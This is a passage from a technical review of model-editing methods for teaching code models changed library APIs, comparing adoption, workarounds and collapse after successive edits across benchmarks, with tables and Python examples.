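ASTRA's 66.7% is not comparable with the generalization scores in the sandbox study. Gu and colleagues edit the model with a reworded version of a task and its reference solution, then test it on the task's original wording, without describing the new interface. In this report's terms, this measures reliability with a paraphrase, and a model could pass by reproducing the program it was edited with. They found that ASTRA had small side effects on unrelated code in the two larger models and larger side effects in the smallest model. They measured these effects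 by teacher forcing on 32 HumanEval problems, not by running programs that the edited models wrote.

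## Passing the tests without using the new API

The pass rate in the changed sandbox includes both programs that call the new interface correctly and programs that never call the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish them in the revised version of their study. They first checked which passing programs use the changed API, then ran a second experiment using only problems that have no workaround.

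### Choosing problems where a workaround means something

A model that always writes `n ** 0.5` for a square root will still do so after an edit about `math.sqrt`, and its programs will pass. Counting these programs as workarounds would be misleading, because the edit had no outdated call to correct. Chhetri and colleagues therefore kept only problems for which the unedited model used the target API. In the first version, the model's original answer could call any API, which is one reason workarounds made up 88% of the successes.

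The filter lowers pass rates considerably. With GRACE on CodeLlama, Pass@5 is 0.64 on all the generalization problems but 0.41 on those left after filtering. The filter removes problems that the model had solved without the changed function, so the library change would not have affected its answers to them.

Some ambiguity remains, because a model may solve the same problem differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose an unedited model always solves certain problems correctly, calling `math.sqrt` in 90% of its attempts at each problem and writing `n ** 0.5` in the rest. If the library renames `math.sqrt`, only the answers with `n ** 0.5` still pass. With five attempts per problem (k = 5), the unchanged model would show at least one workaround on about 41% of these problems (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% at k = 1.

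In these results, "workaround" refers to a type of program and doesn't imply that the model tried to avoid the new function. The model gets no error message during the test, so it can't detect that an old call has stopped working.

### Adoption and workarounds after one edit

These are the results for three combinations of method and model on the filtered problems. The last column gives workarounds as a share of all problems solved.

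| Method and model | Pass@5 | Adoption | Workaround | Workarounds among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, CodeLlama | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 68% |
| PMET, CodeQwen | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 64% |
| MEMIT, CodeLlama | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 38% |

GRACE's pass rate on CodeLlama is 0.41, about three times its adoption rate. Someone who saw only the pass rate would greatly overestimate how often the edited model uses the new interface.

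The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which methods have the larger gap between passing the tests and adopting the new API. On CodeLlama, the gap is 0.28 for GRACE, which leaves the weights unchanged, and 0.06 for MEMIT, which rewrites them. But PMET rewrites weights in much the same way as MEMIT, and its gap on CodeQwen is also 0.28, so the gap doesn't depend only on the type of method. It seems to be large when the edited model can still program well, as CodeQwen can after PMET edits, and small when the edit has badly damaged the model.

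This makes the last column a poor basis for ranking methods. MEMIT has the lowest share of workarounds, but it adopts the new API on fewer problems than GRACE and solves less than half as many. It has few workarounds mainly because it has few successes of any kind. The adoption rate is better for ranking, since an edit can't raise it by breaking the model's other answers.

### Trial division instead of random numbers

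One workaround in the paper solves a problem about prime numbers. The original solution calls `random.randint`, which returns a random whole number between two limits. The edited model's program uses trial division instead, and it passes because the test inputs are small.

Random numbers make it possible to test large numbers for primality quickly. The simplest method of this kind relies on a theorem by Fermat. If n is prime and a is any number from 1 to n − 1, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁶ is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁴ leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime.

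An unlucky choice of a can give the wrong answer. With a = 4, the remainder for 15 is 1, as if 15 were prime. Of the numbers from 2 to 13, only 4 and 11 mislead in this way, so a program that tries several random choices will almost certainly find one that works. The two approaches could look like this:

```python
def is_prime_random(n):
    if n < 4:
        return n in (2, 3)
    for _ in range(20):
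        a = random.randint(2, n - 2)
        if pow(a, n - 1, n) != 1:
            return False
    return True

def is_prime_trial(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

Trial division needs only nine divisions to show that 101 is prime, but up to ten billion for a prime with about 20 digits. The random version needs at most a few thousand multiplications for the larger prime. Trial division would therefore fail a test with one large prime and a time limit.

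For small numbers, though, trial division is arguably the better program. It never gives a wrong answer, whereas rare composite numbers can fool the Fermat test for almost every choice of a. It also behaves the same way on every run, which makes mistakes easier to find.

### When a workaround is a good program

Some workarounds would hold up even with much harder tests. Another problem in the revised benchmark asks for the remainder when aᵇ is divided by 1337, where b arrives as a list of digits. The reference solution joins the digits into one number and calls Python's built-in `pow(a, b, 1337)`. In the changed library, `pow` returns a tuple, so new code has to write `pow(a, b, 1337)[0]`. A program can also do without `pow`:

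```python
def superPow(a, b):
    result = 1
    for digit in b:
        result = result**10 * a**digit % 1337
    return result
```

For a = 2 and the digits 1 and 0, `result` is first 2 and then 2¹⁰ = 1024. The loop takes one short step per digit, so it is fast even when b has thousands of digits. It also works with both versions of the library, so a programmer who only needed the answer would have no reason to reject it.

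How hard a workaround is to write depends on what the library function does. Reimplementing `max` or `pow` takes a few lines, but a handwritten replacement for `torch.linalg.svd` would be long, slow and likely to contain numerical errors. Many of the changes in the revised benchmark affect Python's built-in functions, so it probably allows more easy workarounds than a benchmark built on PyTorch or pandas would. A workaround also defeats the purpose of an edit if the programmer wants a particular function for reasons the tests don't cover, such as keeping a codebase consistent.

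*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) accepts workarounds as correct solutions and measures API use separately. It tests unedited models on 328 problems based on breaking changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt names the library version that the code must work with, and hidden tests run with that version installed. The main score is the share of solutions that pass. The paper also reports an API hit rate, the share of solutions that correctly call all the APIs in the reference solution. This rate can be lower than the pass rate because a correct program may use other APIs.

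In one experiment, models whose first answer had failed received the error from a separate, visible test and could try again. The error gave them evidence that something was wrong with their calls, which the edited models did not have. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after the retry.

| Model | Passes hidden tests (%) | API hit rate (%) | Passes without all the reference APIs, after (%) |
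|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 → 70.4 | 43.8 → 49.4 | at least 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 → 68.0 | 44.5 → 46.3 | at least 21.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 → 65.9 | 46.0 → 47.6 | at least 18.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 40.8 → 66.2 | 52.8 → 54.4 | at least 11.8 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. If 70.4% of Gemini's solutions pass and 49.4% call all the reference APIs, then at least 21.0% pass without calling them all. Some of these solutions may still call the changed function, because a reference solution can call several APIs and leaving out any one of them counts as a miss.

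Pass rates rose by 17 to 26 points, but hit rates rose by less than six. Some of the difference probably comes from models finding another way to solve the problem. A model can also repair a program by correcting an argument, which doesn't change the hit rate if the program already called the right function. In one of Misra and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini called the right plotting function in the Seaborn library but passed it the outdated argument `bw`. At least 12% of GPT-4.5's first attempts called all the right APIs and still failed.

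### A taxonomy of outcomes

Chhetri and colleagues' first version has a taxonomy of what can happen after an edit, with three branches.

| Branch | Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No effective edit | Non-adoption | The new API does not appear |
| | Non-compilation | The program fails the compile check |
| Partial or fragile edit | Partial progress | The program passes some tests but not all |
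| | Sampling fragility | The model succeeds in some attempts but not others |
| | Behavioural instability | The model fails a problem it solved before the edit |
| Functional success | Correct adoption | The program passes all tests with the new API |
| | Workaround success | The program passes all tests without it |
| | Regression leakage | The model now fails an unrelated problem it used to solve |

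These outcomes overlap. A workaround doesn't contain the new API, so it also counts as non-adoption. Sampling fragility, behavioural instability and regression leakage depend on comparing several runs, while the other five describe a single program. Regression leakage also fits oddly under functional success, since it refers to a failure.

MEMIT, PMET and ROME account for 21% of the non-adoption cases, while constrained fine-tuning and the three GRACE settings account for 79%. The lower share doesn't mean that the first three methods were better at introducing the new API, because most of their programs failed to compile and so probably fell into the other category first.

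The four failure stages in the revised version avoid most of this overlap because each program is assigned to the first stage it fails. The lines below are possible endings for the function that computes aᵇ, where `e` is the number formed by the digits in `b`.

| Last line of the program | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `return pow(a, e, 1337[0]` | The brackets don't match | Compilation failure |
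| `return pow(a, e, 1337)` | The function returns a tuple | API adaptation failure |
| `return pow(a, b, 1337)[0]` | `pow` receives a list and raises an error | Execution failure |
| `return pow(a, len(b), 1337)[0]` | The exponent is wrong | Behavioural failure |
| `return result`, after the loop above | All tests pass | Workaround |
| `return pow(a, e, 1337)[0]` | All tests pass | Adoption |

The third and fourth lines are both cases of faulty adoption. After a MALMEN edit, CodeQwen made a mistake similar to the one in the fourth line:

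```python
def superPow(a, b):
    return pow(a, pow(10, len(b) - 1, 1140)[0], 1337)[0]
```

The model wrote `[0]` after both calls, as the changed library requires. But the exponent depends only on how many digits `b` has, not on what they are. When `a` is 2 and `b` is the single digit 3, the program returns 2 instead of 8. When `b` is 10, it happens to return the right answer.

This example shows that an edit can teach a model the new form, since an unedited model would have no reason to put `[0]` after `pow`. The unedited CodeQwen had solved this problem, so either the edit disrupted the rest of the solution or the model made a mistake it would sometimes make anyway.

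### Problems without a workaround

If a problem has no workaround, a program can pass only by calling the changed function, so the pass rate should equal the adoption rate. Chhetri and colleagues used ten such test problems, covering five APIs, in their second experiment. No method scored above 0.20.

The result fits the low adoption rates in the first experiment, but it is limited evidence that edited models do badly when they have no alternative to the new interface. A pass rate of 0.20 on ten problems means only two passed, and old calls still pass on two of the ten because the API change there is a new optional parameter.

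The two solved problems may well be these two. An unedited model that had solved all ten problems with the original library would probably still solve these two in the changed sandbox and fail most of the other eight. It would then score about 0.20, the same as the best edited model. This is an inference from the totals, and a method could instead have solved two of the other problems. A list of the problems each method solved, or an unedited model's score in the changed sandbox, would settle the question.

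If the inference is right, none of the best-scoring methods solved any of the eight problems that require a different call. In that case, the results are good evidence that these methods do not usually work on such problems, but eight problems are too few to show that they never do. A method with a 30% chance of solving each problem would fail all eight about 6% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so less than 0.5% of the time.

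These calculations also treat the problems as independent, but several share an API, and a model that can't use a function in one problem will probably fail the others that need it. Five APIs are too few to represent the 140 in the benchmark. Testing seven methods on three models doesn't help, because every combination is tested on the same five.

Asking for the function by name in the prompt makes larger tests without workarounds possible. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 unedited models for short examples that demonstrate 270 new or changed APIs from Python libraries. They counted an answer as adopting the update if it used the new API at all, even incorrectly, so their count combines adoption and faulty adoption. They then measured how many of these answers ran without an error.

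When the prompt contained only a short description of the update, 74.6% of the answers adopted it, and 42.6% of those ran. These averages suggest that about a third of all answers used the new API and ran. With full documentation, the share of adopting answers that ran rose to 66.4%. Wrong parameters were a common cause of the remaining errors. Models therefore often get the call wrong even when they are given a description of the change and told to use it. The edited models had neither the description nor the instruction, which makes their low scores on the ten problems less surprising.

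### What counts as adopting an optional parameter

The difficulty with optional parameters extends beyond these ten problems. Chhetri and colleagues count a passing program as adoption if it uses the edited API. This works well for most kinds of change, because a program that still uses the API the old way usually fails the tests.

| Change | What a passing call to the API shows |
|---|---|
| Rename | The model used the new name |
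| New required parameter | The model supplied the new argument |
| Reordered parameters | Usually, that the model used the new order |
| Changed return type | Usually, that the model handled the new type |
| New optional parameter | Nothing about the new parameter |

Suppose `all`, which checks whether every item in a list is true, gains an optional parameter. A program that calls `all(x)` uses the edited function and passes its tests, so it would presumably count as adoption. Yet it's the same program that the model would have written before the edit. (UPass@k would exclude it, because it also passes with the original library.)

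Counting only programs that use the new parameter would cause the opposite problem. When a task doesn't need the parameter, `all(x)` is the right call, but the stricter rule would classify it as a workaround. An optional parameter is therefore a useful test of an edit only on tasks that need it.

One solution is to use a different rule for each kind of change. *RustEvo^2* (2025), a Rust benchmark, reports API use separately from Pass@1 and determines it by analysing the code. The program must adapt to the new parameters or return type if the signature changed, use the recommended replacement if the API was deprecated, and account for the new behaviour if the behaviour changed. Rust doesn't allow default values for function parameters, so the problem with `all(x)` can't arise there in the same form. A Python benchmark would need an additional rule for it.

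The adoption rates in the first experiment may also include old calls. If the five kinds of change were equally common among the filtered problems, a fifth would involve an optional parameter. An unedited model would pass nearly all of these with its old calls, so it would score close to 0.20 on adoption. The measured rates of 0.13, 0.16 and 0.10 are all lower.

A rough estimate can also account for the damage each edit did to the model. Pass@5 on specificity measures how many unrelated problems the edited model still solves. Multiplying it by 0.20 gives the expected adoption rate for a model that has learned nothing about the new interface.

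| Method and model | Pass@5 on specificity | Predicted adoption without learning | Measured adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, CodeLlama | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| PMET, CodeQwen | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MEMIT, CodeLlama | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The predictions are close enough to the measured adoption rates that old calls could account for most of the adoption. Old calls would also explain why CodeLlama still had a measurable adoption rate after MEMIT had damaged it so badly. But the estimate assumes that a fifth of the filtered problems involved an optional parameter. If only a twentieth did, old calls would explain less than half of each rate, and the edits would have taught the models something about the new interfaces. Separate adoption rates for each kind of change would show which case is closer to the truth.

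## What happens when API edits accumulate

To stay current with a library, a model needs new edits at every release, on top of those already made. Chhetri and colleagues count 196 deprecated or removed APIs in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, between versions 23 and 24. Tests of single edits use a fresh copy of the model for each change, so they can't measure the effect of many edits in a row. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), a study of models that work with both text and images, describes how side effects too small to notice after one edit can add up, and how a later edit can partly overwrite an earlier one.

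### How each type of method stores many edits

Constrained fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN change the model's weights, so each edit starts from the matrix that the previous edits produced. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the layer originally returned every key unchanged, and ROME edited it so that the key (1, 0) gave (0, 2). Suppose a second edit requires the similar key (0.8, 0.6) to give (2, 0).

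| Key | Wanted output | After the first edit | After the second edit | Both edits computed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.6, 0.24) | (0, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 0) | (0, 2.2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.2, −0.32) | (3.33, −2.67) |

The second edit works but largely undoes the first. ROME protects the outputs for keys that are common in a sample of ordinary text, but that sample doesn't include the keys of earlier edits. Computing the two edits together makes both work, though it does more damage to (0, 1), which neither edit was meant to affect.

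An editing method can handle many edits in one batch and still fail when they arrive one by one. MEMIT has inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that GPT-J broke down after about 1,400 facts when MEMIT inserted them one at a time. Someone maintaining a code model could keep the original weights and recompute all the edits as one batch at each release, but the batch would keep growing.

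With GRACE, each edit usually adds an entry to the memory and leaves the values of older entries unchanged. As entries accumulate, the memory takes up more space and takes longer to search.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting, 2024

Gupta and colleagues made up to 1,000 successive CounterFact edits with ROME. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and its scores on neighbouring facts fell. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost everything. After that, the model also failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer take in new edits.

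They trace both phases to the distance between the edited layer and its original weights. The other layers were trained to work with the original weights, so they work less well as this distance grows. The sudden collapse coincided with a jump in the distance. With ROME, the edit that triggered the collapse also disabled a fresh model, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Accumulation alone therefore did not cause the collapse, since a longer series is also more likely to include a harmful edit. With MEMIT, no single edit had this effect. The model forgot about a third as many facts as with ROME and collapsed only after a long series of edits.

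Constrained fine-tuning did not collapse suddenly, but the model retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured general ability after successive edits, partly using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 45.9% before editing. After ROME edits, it scored 44.2% at 20 edits, 27.0% at 50 and almost zero at 100. With PMET it still scored 45.7% after 1,000 edits, but the similarly sized Mistral-7B fell to zero within 20 PMET edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the paper calls the "muting effect".

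The same study reports that Llama 2's scores fell to zero within 100 edits with GRACE. This is surprising because GRACE acts only near its stored keys. The mathematics score listed after 20 edits, 88.6%, is also likely a misprint, since the model began at 14.4%. Later tests on other models found no such damage.

### Methods built for long sequences, 2026

Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) used their method, HoReN, to make 50,000 successive edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using questions and answers from zsRE. HoReN keeps GRACE's memory but finds entries differently. It scales all keys and queries to length 1, so only the angle between them matters. Before looking for a match, it moves the query part of the way towards the stored keys it most resembles.

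Suppose a match requires a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the stored key is (1, 0). The query (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8, so it would not match. Moving it halfway towards the key and rescaling it to unit length gives about (0.95, 0.32), which matches. An unrelated query should move less, because it resembles many keys about equally. Fang and colleagues take only one such step, because repeating it would eventually pull every query towards the stored keys.

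The table shows their results after 1,000 edits. WISE stores edits in a separate set of weights and uses either that set or the original for each query, while UltraEdit changes the original weights. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three scores.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
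| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

HoReN's overall score stayed above 0.93 up to 50,000 edits, while AlphaEdit's fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000. GRACE's score hardly changed with the number of edits. It recalled almost every edit and left other answers unchanged, but it almost never gave the edited answer when a question was reworded. The arithmetic mean of its three scores would be 0.68, which makes this failure much harder to see than the geometric mean does.

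Other methods still change the weights but try to keep successive edits from interfering with one another. *More Edits, More Stable*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that the editors that last longest all rescale each edit's gradients using running statistics from earlier edits. Performance collapsed immediately without this step. They prove that, combined with a suitable form of regression, the rescaling limits the size of the updates and brings them increasingly close to right angles to one another. In the table of keys above, the second edit would have left the first intact if their keys had been at right angles.

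*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Repeated edits do not change the weight matrix's overall size or its condition number, which measures how strongly the matrix can magnify small errors. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) instead penalises drift from the original weights. It reports stable results for up to 10,000 edits on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and better preservation of general abilities, including coding.

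A library may also change the same function twice, so that a new edit has to replace an old one. If HoReN receives a different answer for a stored prompt, it adds a new entry and keeps the old one, which would leave two entries with the same key. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* tests repeated revisions of the same fact. Its method, CoRSA, is designed to preserve the lead that the new answer has over the old one in log-probability. The lead is certain to survive later training if

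γ > −⟨∇m, Δ⟩ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

Here γ is the lead after the edit, Δ is the later change to the weights, and ∇m is the direction in which the lead grows fastest. κ is an upper limit on how sharply the lead can curve as the weights change. Suppose γ is 2, the later change has length 1, and the first term on the right is 0.5. With κ = 2, the right-hand side is 1.5, which is less than γ, so the model keeps the new answer. With κ = 4, it is 2.5, and the model might return to the old answer. CoRSA is therefore designed to increase γ and reduce κ. After repeated revisions, editing with CoRSA had erased 27.5% of unrelated knowledge, compared with 46.1% for the best rival method.

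These long sequences consist of facts, so even HoReN's results say little about writing a new program with a changed API.

### Successive API edits in the first sandbox study

Chhetri and colleagues applied successive API edits in both versions of their study. In the first version, they report that correctness dropped by 60% to 80% after a few edits, and that more than half of the loss came within the first 10 to 20 edits. CodeQwen held up best and DeepSeek-Coder failed earliest. GRACE kept a moderate pass rate over longer sequences than the other methods.

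Much of this drop may have been present after the first edit. A single edit with GRACE lowered the pass rate on new problems by 62% to 64% in all three models, probably because the models kept calling functions that the sandbox had removed. A fall of 60% from the original score is therefore weak evidence of accumulated damage, though the further losses and the complete collapse of some models are better evidence.

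With constrained fine-tuning, no model ever wrote a new function's name after one edit. After successive edits, the models began to write the new names, but mostly in programs that didn't work. This faulty adoption rose from 0% to 34.0% for CodeLlama and 36.5% for CodeQwen, while correct adoption rose only modestly.

The limit on each weight change may explain why this took many edits. Chhetri and colleagues allowed each weight to move by at most 0.0001. If that limit applies relative to the weights left by the previous edit, 100 edits can move a weight by up to 0.01. Several edits may also involve the same API, so they train the model on its new name repeatedly. Accumulated edits would also carry over unrelated details of the training programs, which could be why the rest of the code got worse.

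### Scores after successive edits in the revised version

The tables give Compiles@5 followed by Pass@5, or a single 0 where both are zero. Both scores were 1.00 before editing. The first table covers generalization.

| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.29 |
| GRACE | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
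| A-GRACE | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| MALMEN | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0 |
| ROME | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The second covers specificity.

| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.81 |
| A-GRACE | 0 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0 |
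| MALMEN | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0 |
| ROME | 0.15 / 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

When edits accumulated, MALMEN, MEMIT, PMET and ROME left every model unable to solve any problems, including those unrelated to the edits. Single PMET edits had barely harmed CodeQwen, so testing one edit did not predict this failure.

Almost none of the answers from two of the models compiled after editing with A-GRACE either, though it doesn't change their weights. Its encoder brings related prompts closer together, which makes it easier for a stored entry to affect the wrong prompt. If each entry affected 1% of unrelated prompts, independently of the others, 100 entries would affect 63% of them, and 469 entries, one for each reliability problem, would affect 99%. This could explain wrong answers, but it probably doesn't explain the failure to compile, because a stored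 program that reappears in response to the wrong prompt should still compile. The stored values may produce broken text when they act on prompts they were not trained for.

### Code that compiles and does nothing

After successive PMET edits, CodeQwen's output compiled for every problem but passed the tests for none. The model had collapsed into repeating `def` without spaces. This compiles because Python reads the result as one long name, and a name alone on a line is valid syntax.

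| Output | Syntax | Calls to check | When run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def def def` | invalid | not reached | not reached |
| `defdefdef` | valid | none | `NameError`: nothing has this name |
| Empty text | valid | none | No error, but the tests find no function |

The sandbox also compares a program's calls with the changed interface, but it has nothing to compare if the program makes no calls. The first version of the study counted a `NameError` as a compile error, so the same output would probably have scored zero. An empty answer, like those from the muted models of 2024, is also valid Python, and a compile check could accept it unless the check excluded empty programs.

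The paper lists a Compiles@1 of 0.00 and a Compiles@3 of 1.00 for the same model on specificity. These can't both be right, because if no single program compiles, no group of three contains one that does. The 0.00 is probably a misprint.

### What the Shapley shares add

Chhetri and colleagues again use Shapley values to divide each loss between failures to compile and failures after compiling. The shares below are for generalization.

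| Method and model | Compiles@5 | Pass@5 | Share of the loss due to compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, all three models | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| PMET, CodeQwen | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| ROME, CodeLlama | 0.18 | 0.00 | 41% |
| MALMEN, CodeLlama | 0.61 | 0.00 | 19% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, CodeQwen | 0.88 | 0.42 | 15% |
| GRACE, CodeQwen | 0.67 | 0.58 | 71% |

MEMIT and PMET both reduced CodeQwen's pass rate to zero. The model no longer wrote valid Python after the MEMIT edits, while after the PMET edits it wrote valid Python that did nothing useful.

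The 100% for MEMIT depends on a convention for cases where no program compiles. When some programs compile but none pass, the formula gives compiling a share of (1 − C)/2, where C is Compiles@5, so the share cannot exceed 50%. For ROME on CodeLlama it is (1 − 0.18)/2, or 41%. When nothing compiles, the pass rate among compiling programs is undefined. The paper says it sets this rate to zero, which would give MEMIT a share of 50%, but the reported 100% follows only if the rate stays at its original value of 1. Most of the gap between ROME's 41% and MEMIT's 100% therefore comes from this choice, so Compiles@5 is a safer way to compare the two.

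After constrained fine-tuning, CodeQwen still wrote valid Python for 99% of the unrelated problems but solved only 35% of them. Compile failures account for only 0.5% of the loss in specificity, so nearly all of the damage would go unnoticed if the code were checked only for whether it compiles.

### Did GRACE learn the changes or leave the model alone?

GRACE has the highest generalization pass rates for two of the three models and comes close to A-GRACE for the third. But a method that does nothing would also avoid collapse, and three results suggest that GRACE did very little on new problems.

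GRACE's specificity scores after successive edits are within 0.02 of its scores after one edit, so the growing memory barely affected unrelated prompts. Its generalization scores fell by 0.11 or 0.12 in every model, although more entries in memory should raise them if the memory transfers to new problems. In Fang and colleagues' tests on facts, GRACE rarely applied an edit even to a reworded version of the same question.

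Generalization could drop without any change in the model if the sandbox contained all the changed functions at once. A program that calls both `math.sqrt` and `max` might compile when one of them has changed but fail when both have. This would have to happen to only 13% to 16% of the programs that compiled after a single edit to account for the fall in compile rates. Unrelated problems would not be affected, which fits the stable specificity scores. Wrongly applied entries could also lower generalization, but they would probably have lowered specificity as well.

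Constrained fine-tuning may have taught the model something when edits accumulated. After single edits, multiplying GRACE's compile rate on generalization by another method's compile rate on specificity gave roughly that method's actual generalization score, as would be expected if the method had taught the model nothing. After accumulated edits, the same calculation gives figures far below constrained fine-tuning's actual scores.

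| Model | Predicted Compiles@5 on generalization | Actual, constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| CodeQwen | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The fine-tuned models' calls fitted the changed interfaces more often than this estimate allows for, consistent with the rise in faulty adoption in the first version. This evidence is not conclusive, because programs that make no library calls could also raise the compile rate. But CodeQwen also solved a larger share of the generalization problems (0.42) than of the unrelated ones (0.35), the reverse of the pattern after single edits. Fine-tuning probably taught the models something about the new functions while damaging their ability to use them in a working program.

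GRACE may still have stored the edited examples reliably, which would help a programmer who repeats one of those requests exactly. In the revised version, Chhetri and colleagues separate adoption from workarounds only for single edits, so workarounds and old calls that still work could account for most of the passing solutions behind the pass rates of 0.52 to 0.58.
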